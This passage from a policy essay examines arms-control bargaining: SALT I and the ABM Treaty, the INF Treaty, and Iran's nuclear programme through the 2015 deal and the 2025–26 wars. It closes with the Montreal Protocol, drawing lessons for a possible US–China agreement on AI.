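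The administration spent the next year trying to get better terms than it had offered. In March 1971 it proposed four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, which Soviet negotiators considered absurd. Two of Kissinger's staff had already told him that, in the worst attack they expected by 1979, four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. In August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for defending missile fields. He kept demanding the sites because the administration had asked Congress for them and the demand put pressure on Moscow.

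### What each side gave up in 1972

By early 1971 the talks were stuck. The two sides disagreed about whether to count American nuclear forces in Europe, and Moscow wanted to concentrate on missile defence. The Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time, because their own missile defence system, Safeguard, was what they could offer in exchange for those limits. Kissinger settled the dispute in secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 20 May Nixon announced that the two governments would negotiate an ABM agreement and a freeze on offensive weapons together.

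Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. People often call the pair SALT I.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field. It banned nationwide defences and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The United States therefore gave up 10 of its 12 planned sites, and the Soviet Union gave up the chance to extend its defences far beyond Moscow. The Nixon administration soon dropped the Washington site because of congressional and public opposition, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each.

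The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union had to stop expanding its land-based force, which had been growing quickly. In return, the United States accepted a Soviet lead in land-based launchers, about 1,600 to 1,050. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* calls this omission the "MIRV mistake" of Nixon and Kissinger. The United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and wanted to keep its advantage, but the Soviet Union soon caught up and fitted multiple warheads to its larger missiles. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without breaking the agreement.

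### How much did the bargaining chip achieve?

Safeguard, the American missile defence system, probably helped bring Moscow to an agreement. Soviet negotiators raised concerns about it in the first round of talks, and Moscow eventually agreed to discuss offensive missiles alongside missile defence. But Moscow also had its own reasons to limit ABM systems. In August 1970 the CIA noted that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. If so, it would have given up little by signing a treaty.

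The United States was also trading away missile defences it might have lost anyway. Kissinger's staff warned him in January 1971 that Congress was unlikely to fund a nationwide defence and might cancel Safeguard. The programme kept some value as a bargaining chip because Moscow could not be sure what Congress would do. If the Senate had firmly rejected Safeguard in 1969, that uncertainty would have been gone.

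Nixon and Kissinger had also hoped to exchange progress on arms for Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East, but they had little success. Moscow could trade limits on one kind of missile for limits on another, but a demand for cooperation around the world was much vaguer and affected its relations with its allies.

The agreement did not require the two rivals to stop competing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty served disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reports that recent scholars think the American approach to SALT was far more competitive than older accounts suggest. If these scholars are right, a government can reach a useful agreement with a rival while still trying to get ahead of it.

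### NATO's two-track decision

SALT I left out Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the American mainland. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy a new one, the SS-20, which was mobile, had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and carried three warheads. Western Europeans saw it as a serious threat. Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet official who worked on the defence industry, later said that a handful of defence chiefs had approved the missile without expert advice, under pressure from its designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton use his account in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* as an example of how Soviet weapons decisions ignored their political effects.

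In October 1977, West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, drew attention to the gap in SALT. NATO had no missile in Europe equivalent to the Soviet SS-20. If the Soviet Union used SS-20s there, an American president could answer only with long-range weapons, which might provoke a Soviet attack on American cities. Europeans feared that the president would not take that risk.

On 12 December 1979 NATO adopted its two-track decision. The United States would offer to negotiate limits on these missiles. If the talks failed, it would start deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe in 1983. The Pershing II particularly alarmed Moscow. Soviet estimates put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20 (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). Either way, Soviet leaders would have very little time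 to decide whether a warning was real.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel all the new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. Critics said he had designed the offer to be refused, since Moscow would have to destroy hundreds of existing missiles to prevent the arrival of American ones. Some allies also had doubts, and British officials cared more about getting the new missiles than about reaching an agreement.

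In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a more limited deal that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe and kept the Pershing II out. Both governments rejected it.

### The walk-out and the return to talks

Relations became dangerous in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against missiles, partly from space. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to believing an attack was under way.

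On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment. The next day, as the first missiles were arriving, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva. NATO had carried out its threat, and the immediate result was that negotiations on these weapons stopped.

Reagan's language had already begun to change. That November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that his government should tell them it did not intend to attack. In a speech in January 1984 he imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain together and finding how much they had in common. He did not stop the deployment. In January 1985, after his re-election, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to new talks on intermediate-range, long-range and space weapons.

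The talks opened on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. His predecessor's government had therefore agreed to return while American missiles were still arriving in Europe. The walk-out had failed to stop them. But the older leaders had offered little beyond talking, and the main concessions came under Gorbachev:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, beginning with deep cuts that include intermediate-range missiles in Europe |
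| October 1986 | At a summit in Reykjavik he agrees to leave British and French weapons out, but links any deal to limits on SDI |
| February 1987 | He drops the link to SDI |
| April 1987 | He agrees to include shorter-range missiles and offers stricter inspections than Washington wants |
| July 1987 | He agrees to destroy the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe |
| August 1987 | West Germany promises to scrap its 72 older Pershing missiles |

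Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

### What the inspectors saw

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them:

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 677, including 234 Pershing IIs |
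| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every one the United States gave up. But these missiles made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the world's nuclear arsenals, and each side could keep the warheads it removed from them.

Verification under the 1987 treaty went much further than in 1972. Before signing, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and their locations. The Soviet list covered 133 sites in three countries and the American one 34 sites in six, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Each side updated its data every six months and normally gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles. In the first three years, 129 American inspection teams watched missiles being destroyed, while 64 others escorted Soviet inspectors, according to the Federation of American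 Scientists. Soviet inspectors also kept a permanent watch on a factory site at Magna, Utah.

Soviet staff papers from October 1987 show why lists alone would not have been enough. Gorbachev had agreed to destroy the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet Union had tested only to 400 kilometres, which put it outside the treaty's limits. Staff wrote that its real range was up to 600 kilometres and suggested keeping this from the Americans. The deception would have done little harm, because the missile was going to be scrapped anyway, but it shows that even a government making large concessions was considering false declarations.

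### Why Moscow changed its position

Brookings (2016) observes that the zero option made no progress between 1981 and 1983, but a treaty became possible between 1985 and 1987. In the meantime, the United States had deployed its missiles, the Soviet Union had changed leaders and Reagan had softened his tone.

There is good evidence that deploying the American missiles shaped the 1987 treaty. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple", and he wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed this danger. Without the Pershing IIs, Washington would have had no comparable weapon to offer in exchange for the SS-20s. The final terms were also Reagan's, extended to more missiles.

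It is weaker evidence that deployment caused Moscow to agree when it did. The first Pershings had been in West Germany for more than three years when Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI. Early in that period, Soviet leaders had prepared for a long confrontation. Dobrynin, who was still ambassador in Washington then, concluded that "Reagan's belligerence backfired".

Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing better, because another Soviet leader could have faced the same Pershings and refused a deal. Soviet military planners had realised in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would make their own plans for conquest impossible, but Communist Party doctrine required them to predict victory. Gorbachev acted on such doubts and overrode the officers who thought he was going too far. He kept his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the discussion in which he gave up the Oka missile.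 In May 1987, after a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister, who had called the concession a "state crime".

Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country could not revive until it was free of the arms race. But the economy had been in trouble under earlier leaders too, and the treaty scrapped such a small share of the arsenal that it saved little money. The economic argument works only if Gorbachev saw the treaty as a step toward larger cuts. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), he did, pressing for a 50% cut in long-range weapons and offering to reduce conventional forces in Europe by a quarter.

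The Archive's documents also show why Gorbachev moved in February 1987. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan politically, and that Reagan would negotiate seriously only if Moscow made a major new offer. Yakovlev also wanted to offset the harm that resuming nuclear tests would do to Soviet popularity in Europe. He did not argue that the American missiles left Moscow no choice.

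At Reykjavik, Gorbachev feared SDI, Reagan's planned missile defense system, and insisted on limits to it. Reagan refused, so they reached no agreement. The 1987 treaty became possible after Soviet scientists helped convince Gorbachev that the system would not work, and he stopped insisting on limits. This sequence is evidence against the claim by some of Reagan's admirers that SDI deserves credit for the treaty.

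Reassurance probably also mattered. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan's goodwill and wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev. The National Security Archive (2016) found that Reagan took the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons seriously, while many of his officials dismissed it as propaganda. The historian Beth Fischer, who once described a "Reagan reversal" in 1983–84, now puts more weight on his consistent hatred of nuclear weapons. If she is right, the softer speeches revealed an aim that his earlier language had hidden from Moscow.

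Most likely, the Pershing missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade, and Gorbachev was willing to do it. A Soviet leader who wanted better relations might have cut the SS-20s without them, but he would have had much less to show his generals in return. Reagan's friendlier manner made it easier to believe that a concession would not just lead to another threat.

### What made the pressure negotiable

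Safeguard and the Pershing missiles pressured Moscow over a particular kind of weapon, and the United States was willing to give them up in return for limits on Soviet missiles. In the INF case, the US demand was public and exact from 1981. Moscow knew how many missiles it had to destroy and what it would get in return, and it did not have to change its political system or foreign policy first. Today's chip controls on China could also be traded for an agreement, but the United States has not stated comparable terms for lifting them.

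A definite offer also restricts the government that makes it. In 1970 the Americans proposed defending only the two capitals and then found it hard to justify asking for more. In February 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his German counterpart that he had reservations about the zero option, but that NATO could not reject it while the two-track decision stood. Gorbachev could accept the proposal, and the sponsors who disliked it had to go along.

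Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative also put pressure on Moscow, but he would not trade it away. If a government refuses to give up a weapon, the weapon may frighten a rival without giving that rival a reason to sign an agreement.

Weapons built as bargaining chips also gain supporters, so a president may have to overcome opposition from his own side to trade them away. In March 1971, Nixon worried that senators who had backed Safeguard would turn against the arms talks if an agreement put its sites at risk. Britain wanted the Euromissiles for their own sake, to tie American nuclear forces to Europe's defence.

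### How the treaties ended

The United States opened its one ABM site in North Dakota, and Congress soon closed it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew so that the country could build defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. Shortly before the decision, Burr noted that Russia still saw the treaty as a source of stability.

The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a banned missile, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American inspectors had no right to visit a Russian site and check. President Donald Trump gave the alleged violation as his reason for leaving. The treaty had also become less attractive to both countries because it did not limit China, which was building missiles of the same kind.

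## Iran: sanctions, the 2015 nuclear deal and its collapse

The missile treaties bound two countries of similar strength. Iran has faced much stronger countries, which have spent twenty years using sanctions and diplomacy to try to limit its nuclear programme. Iran kept expanding the programme through the early sanctions, accepted strict limits and inspections in a 2015 deal, and went far beyond those limits after the United States left the deal in 2018. By December 2026, after two wars, no agreement limited the programme and inspectors could not say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

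### Why the level of enrichment matters

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas, a process known as enrichment. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and most of the work comes early. The standard formula for enrichment work gives these figures, assuming the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235:

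| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Work already done towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | power stations | 64% |
| 20% | research reactors | 90% |
| 60% | almost no civilian use | 98% |
| 90% | bombs | 100% |

A country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% is very close to having material for a bomb, though it would still have to build the weapon. The safest demand for outsiders was that Iran not enrich at all. Iran replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to a civilian programme.

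### Sanctions and centrifuges, 2006 to 2013

Iran paused enrichment in 2003 during talks with Britain, France and Germany. In 2005 it proposed a phased plan that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans, with American backing, wanted Iran to have none. That summer Iran elected a more confrontational president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and in early 2006 it resumed enrichment.

The UN Security Council passed four sanctions resolutions between December 2006 and June 2010. They mostly restricted arms, nuclear and missile goods, and the property of particular people and companies. The United States and the European Union later imposed the measures that hurt Iran's whole economy.

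American sanctions worked by threatening foreign banks, which need an account at an American bank to make payments in dollars. Cohen (2013), then the US Treasury official in charge of sanctions, told Congress that a law of December 2011 put those accounts at risk for any bank that dealt with Iran's central bank without permission. Since oil buyers paid through the central bank, the law also hit oil exports. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012.

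Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by mid-2013. Its economy shrank by 9% in the two years to March 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2017). Cohen's successor, Adam Szubin, estimated in *Written Testimony of Adam J. Szubin* (2015) that the economy was a fifth smaller than it would have been on its earlier path. That estimate probably overstates the effect of sanctions, because Ahmadinejad's government had also managed the economy badly.

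Over the same years Iran installed far more centrifuges:

| Date | Pressure on Iran | Centrifuges installed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2006 | no UN sanctions yet | 164 |
| Late 2007 | two UN sanctions resolutions | about 3,000 |
| Late 2011 | four resolutions; American banking sanctions | more than 8,000 |
| Late 2013 | oil exports down by more than half | about 19,000 |

Only about half of the 19,000 centrifuges were running, and Iran may have installed some of them to have something to trade. Sabotage did not stop the program's growth either. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. This is a discouraging precedent for plans to covertly sabotage a rival's AI projects.

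### The secret talks in Oman

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012, hosted by its ruler, Sultan Qaboos. That meeting achieved little. In March 2013 a more senior American team, led by Deputy Secretary of State William Burns, returned with the new message that President Obama was willing to consider letting Iran keep a small enrichment programme if it accepted strict limits and close inspection.

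In June Iranians elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to revive the economy and improve relations with the West. The secret talks sped up after he took office in August. On 24 November Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under its terms, a final agreement would include an enrichment programme with limits that both sides accepted.

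Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted its 20% stockpile, and let inspectors into its main enrichment plants every day. In return it got a small part of its frozen money and some trade relief, but the main sanctions stayed. The Treasury's *Testimony on Iran of Acting Under Secretary Szubin* (2015) put Iran's lost oil sales in 2014 at more than $40 billion, over four times the value of that year's relief. Each side gave up something it could take back, much as Jervis suggested in proposing to divide a large bargain into small exchanges.

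### The limits of 2015

The seven governments completed the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. Its main limits were these:

| | Before the talks succeeded | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,000, of 19,000 installed | 5,060 | 10 years |
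| Inspection of uranium mines and mills | little | continuous monitoring | 25 years |
| Inspection of centrifuge workshops | little | continuous monitoring | 20 years |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could also ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, a procedure lasting at most 24 days would settle the dispute. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean up in that time, though Iran might have been able to hide weapons work that didn't involve uranium.

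American officials judged the agreement by how long Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb if it broke the rules. Szubin said it would grow fivefold, to at least a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units of enrichment work, and one of Iran's older centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. The work would therefore take 5,060 machines just over a year and 19,000 machines about three and a half months. A stockpile of enriched uranium would shorten both times because part of the work is already done, but rearranging the machines would cause delays.

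Iran had to cut back its nuclear program before it got any benefit from the 2015 deal. The United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear-related sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed most of its centrifuges and sent about 11,000 kg of enriched uranium to Russia. The United States kept its general trade embargo and its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights.

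A "snapback" clause allowed UN sanctions to return if Iran cheated. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and sanctions would resume after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return. Baruch had tried to abolish the veto over punishments in 1946, whereas the 2015 deal kept the veto but made it a way to restore sanctions.

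### Did sanctions or the concession bring the deal?

Advocates of firm pressure say that sanctions led Iran to negotiate. Szubin told Congress there could be "no doubt" that they had helped. The timing and Rouhani's campaign support this claim, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020) also concludes that sanctions contributed to Iran's decision. The sanctions were also conditional, since the countries that joined them wanted to settle the nuclear dispute and Tehran could see which steps would bring relief.

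Some wanted more sanctions. Clawson (2015), of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, testified in January 2015 that Iran adapts to any level of sanctions, so only a steady supply of new ones would sway its leaders. He cited Iran's new budget, which assumed oil exports would stay at about their existing level. Six months later Iran accepted the agreement, although Congress had passed no new sanctions. Clawson's forecast may have failed partly because a fall in the oil price had put more pressure on Iran. According to Szubin's figures, Iran's oil income was less than a quarter of its peak by March 2015.

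The other reading is that talks succeeded only when Washington stopped demanding zero enrichment. Iran had refused that demand both when sanctions were light and when they were severe. Burns brought the new American position to Oman three months before Rouhani's election, so the change of president cannot fully explain the success. On this reading, the years of pressure also seem to have left the United States with worse terms. In 2005 Iran had offered to start with 3,000 centrifuges, and in 2015 the United States settled for 5,060. But the 2005 offer was less favorable than those numbers suggest, because Iran planned to expand later and had not accepted inspections as strict as those of 2015.

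The two readings explain different parts of the deal. Sanctions made relief valuable to Iran, and the US concession on enrichment let Iran get that relief on terms its leaders could accept. Iran's centrifuges also put pressure on Washington. Obama could see that the programme would grow each year he waited for Iran to give in, which helps explain why he moved first.

### Maximum pressure

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment, to missile development and to support for groups such as Hezbollah. Sanctions would continue until Iran changed course on all of these.

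Szubin had warned in 2015 against rejecting the deal to seek a "much better" one. He expected other countries to stop cooperating, which would leave Washington with neither an agreement nor effective sanctions. Other governments did object, but the sanctions were still effective because foreign companies left Iran for fear of losing access to the American market. Iran's real income per person fell by about 14% in 2018 and 2019, more than twice as fast as under the sanctions of 2012 to 2015.

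Yet Iran accepted none of the larger demands. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019) found that sanctions had little observable effect on Iran's main strategic aims. Iran had supported armed groups and developed missiles while sanctions were in force, while they were suspended and after they returned.

Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year after Trump left, hoping that Europe would make up for some of its losses. It then broke them in stages:

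| Date | What Iran did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg and 3.67% limits | Washington had ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| January 2020 | Said it would no longer observe limits on centrifuges | An American strike had killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Resumed enrichment to 20% | Attackers had killed a leading nuclear scientist |
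| April 2021 | Began enrichment to 60% | Sabotage had damaged its main enrichment plant |

Iran's escalation after each blow fits the spiral model, but it also fits a bargaining strategy of building up something to trade. Either way, greater economic pain than in 2012 led to a larger nuclear programme and no agreement.

President Biden offered to return to the 2015 deal, which allowed Iran to enrich uranium. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021 and came close to success twice in 2022, but failed. Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not leave the deal again, and Biden could not give one. The two sides also disagreed over the IAEA's investigation of old nuclear sites and the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization.

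| Period | Sanctions | Did Washington accept some enrichment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | light | no | a temporary pause |
| 2010–12 | severe | no | more centrifuges |
| 2013–15 | severe | yes | an agreement with inspections |
| 2018–20 | more severe | no | Iran broke the limits |
| 2021–22 | severe | yes | talks failed |

Iran agreed to a deal only when it faced severe sanctions and could keep some enrichment. The same two conditions were not enough in 2021 and 2022, after Washington had broken the first deal. Nobody offered to accept enrichment while sanctions were light, so these cases cannot show whether Iran would have agreed without severe sanctions.

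### From talks to war

Trump restored his maximum pressure campaign in February 2025, and in March he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, demanding a nuclear deal within about two months. Khamenei refused at first, but reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. The threat therefore produced talks, which are the weakest step toward joining an agreement.

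What Iran had to do was less clear. In April the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might enrich uranium to 3.67%, then said the next day that it must stop enrichment entirely. Iranian media reported that Iran had offered to return to 3.67% temporarily in exchange for access to frozen money and permission to export oil. On 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. Nine days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

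Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, by the agency's standard of about 42 kg per bomb. The strikes destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but also ended much of the verification. Inspectors have since been unable to establish how much of the uranium survived or where it is, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

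In late August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause, and UN sanctions returned a month later. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by withdrawing from the deal.

Talks with Iran resumed in February 2026. On 28 February, while the talks were still under way, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. A ceasefire followed in April, along with an American naval blockade of Iran.

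In June the two countries signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials read its fourteen points to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives their version. Compared with the 2015 deal, it promised Iran more and settled less:

| | 2015 agreement | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | no more than 3.67% | left to later talks |
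| Existing stockpile | nearly all of it sent abroad or diluted | at least diluted in Iran, by a method to be agreed |
| Sanctions | nuclear sanctions lifted after inspectors confirmed Iran's steps | all sanctions to end on a schedule to be agreed; oil exports allowed at once |
| Other benefits | access to frozen funds | access to frozen funds and a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction |

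The memorandum was a framework for ending a war, so its terms might have become stricter in a final deal. But the memorandum is poor evidence that more pressure had won a better deal. By then Iran also had leverage it had lacked in 2015, because closing the strait had raised fuel prices worldwide.

The exchange worked for a few days. The United States lifted its blockade, and Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, endorsed direct talks (Deccan Chronicle, *US Lifts Blockade of Iran and Iranian Supreme Leader Endorses Direct Talks*, 2026). Two weeks later in Doha, negotiators discussed shipping and money but made no progress on nuclear issues, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. The 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ended on 17 August.

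### The position in December 2026

Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but the strait is nearly closed and the American blockade is back. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said in early December that five or six ships a day were passing through, compared with more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day, before the war. People's Daily reported in *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still regarded the June memorandum as a basis for talks, provided Washington was serious.

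No direct talks are planned. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 4 December) that Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before they meet. American officials refuse to make concessions just to get a meeting. The same problem held up September's talks in New York on reopening the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026).

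The American demand on enrichment is again unclear. In October Vice President JD Vance asked for "meaningful" cuts, but it was unclear whether he was backing away from a demand for zero enrichment or describing a first step, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). Iran might make a deal on its stockpile if the uranium stays in the country, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, told Lebanese television that Iran would not remove "a single atom". In 2015 it shipped tonnes of uranium to Russia. The present stock is much more useful for making bombs, and Iran has much less reason to expect that giving it up would bring lasting sanctions relief.

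### Why a promise to lift penalties is hard to believe

The country under pressure often has to give up something lasting in exchange for relief that a later government can cancel. Suppose relief is worth 2 a year to a rival for ten years, and dismantling its programme costs it 10 at the start. If *p* is the chance that the deal lasts, and it otherwise collapses after two years, then:

expected relief = 20*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 16*p*

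The rival gains only if *p* is above 37.5%. If it can keep enough machinery to rebuild, so that it gives up only 6 by joining, the threshold falls to 12.5%. Iran's leaders made roughly this choice in 2015. They put thousands of centrifuges into storage under inspection and kept their scientists, so they could start again when Trump left the deal after less than two and a half years of sanctions relief. Iran was probably willing to sign partly because it could keep a programme, which was the feature critics disliked most.

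In this example, harsher sanctions can make up for distrust. Doubling the sanctions doubles the value of ending them, so a 6% chance that the deal lasts is enough to justify accepting it. But this works only if the extra pressure does not make the promise less believable, and if the worst result of a broken promise is renewed sanctions. A government that fears attack after disarming may find no amount of trade worth the risk.

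Several measures could make a promise harder to break, though each has failed at least once. The Security Council endorsed the 2015 agreement, but the United States still left it. The June 2026 memorandum offers the same kind of endorsement. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to make but not much harder to leave, since the United States also withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties. In 2018, European governments promised to protect trade with Iran, but they could not make their companies risk American penalties.

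Sanctions relief can disappoint even when the government that promised it keeps its word. Szubin (2016) told the Senate that some businesses were still hesitant to deal with Iran four months after sanctions ended. Banks are not obliged to return when a ban is lifted, and they may stay away if they expect it to come back. Szubin argued that if the United States broke its commitments, it would damage its credibility and make sanctions less effective elsewhere. The talks of 2021 and 2022 support that warning.

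### Libya gives up its weapons

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme along with the means to rebuild it. His government had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but had not enriched any significant amount of uranium. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, his envoys approached British intelligence. In October, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Qaddafi announced in December that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and aircraft soon took key equipment to Tennessee.

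Fear of invasion may have hastened the decision, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years. In 1999 it had handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and its representatives had offered to discuss chemical weapons. The United States delivered the promised relief, lifting most of its sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006.

In 2011 Qaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months. In October an air strike hit his convoy, and rebels then captured and killed him.

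Western governments can say that they kept their 2003 bargain with Qaddafi, which did not permit him to attack his own people, but Iran and North Korea took Libya's disarmament as a warning. In March 2011 Khamenei mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West, and North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament an invasion tactic. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libyan model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang reacted furiously.

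Iran signed the 2015 deal four years after Qaddafi's death, so Libya's fate did not make agreement impossible. It probably did make agreement harder, because leaders became less willing to give up the means to rebuild a nuclear program. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, both during negotiations, make it harder still. Araghchi now says Tehran wants conditions that would prevent further attacks, but it is difficult for Washington to promise that credibly after two wars.

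### How far Iran resembles China

Iran was far weaker than the countries pressing it. In 2015 its economy was about a fortieth the size of America's and depended heavily on oil exports. China's economy is more than half the size of America's. The coalition that pressed Iran included China, which voted for the UN sanctions, but no comparable coalition is ready to press China over AI. China can also retaliate quickly, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports.

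This weakness makes the failures more informative than the success. If sanctions, sabotage and bombing could not make Iran give up enrichment altogether, similar methods are unlikely to make China give up advanced AI or accept permanent second place. The 2015 deal would be harder to repeat with China, because the sanctions that helped produce it would cost far more to impose and would probably do less damage.

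An AI agreement would also differ from the 2015 deal, in which only Iran accepted nuclear limits, in exchange for sanctions relief. It would have to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones, which would give China something more valuable than sanctions relief. China could also respond more effectively if the United States broke the agreement and resumed unrestricted development, because it could do the same, whereas Iran could only rebuild its centrifuges, which took years.

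## The Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-members

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, penalised any country that stayed outside it, whereas the sanctions on Iran targeted one country. Members would stop trading the chemicals controlled by the treaty with non-members. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes that every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Several proposals for AI copy the penalty. But China and India refused to join until richer countries agreed to pay their costs, so supporters of diplomacy can also cite the treaty.

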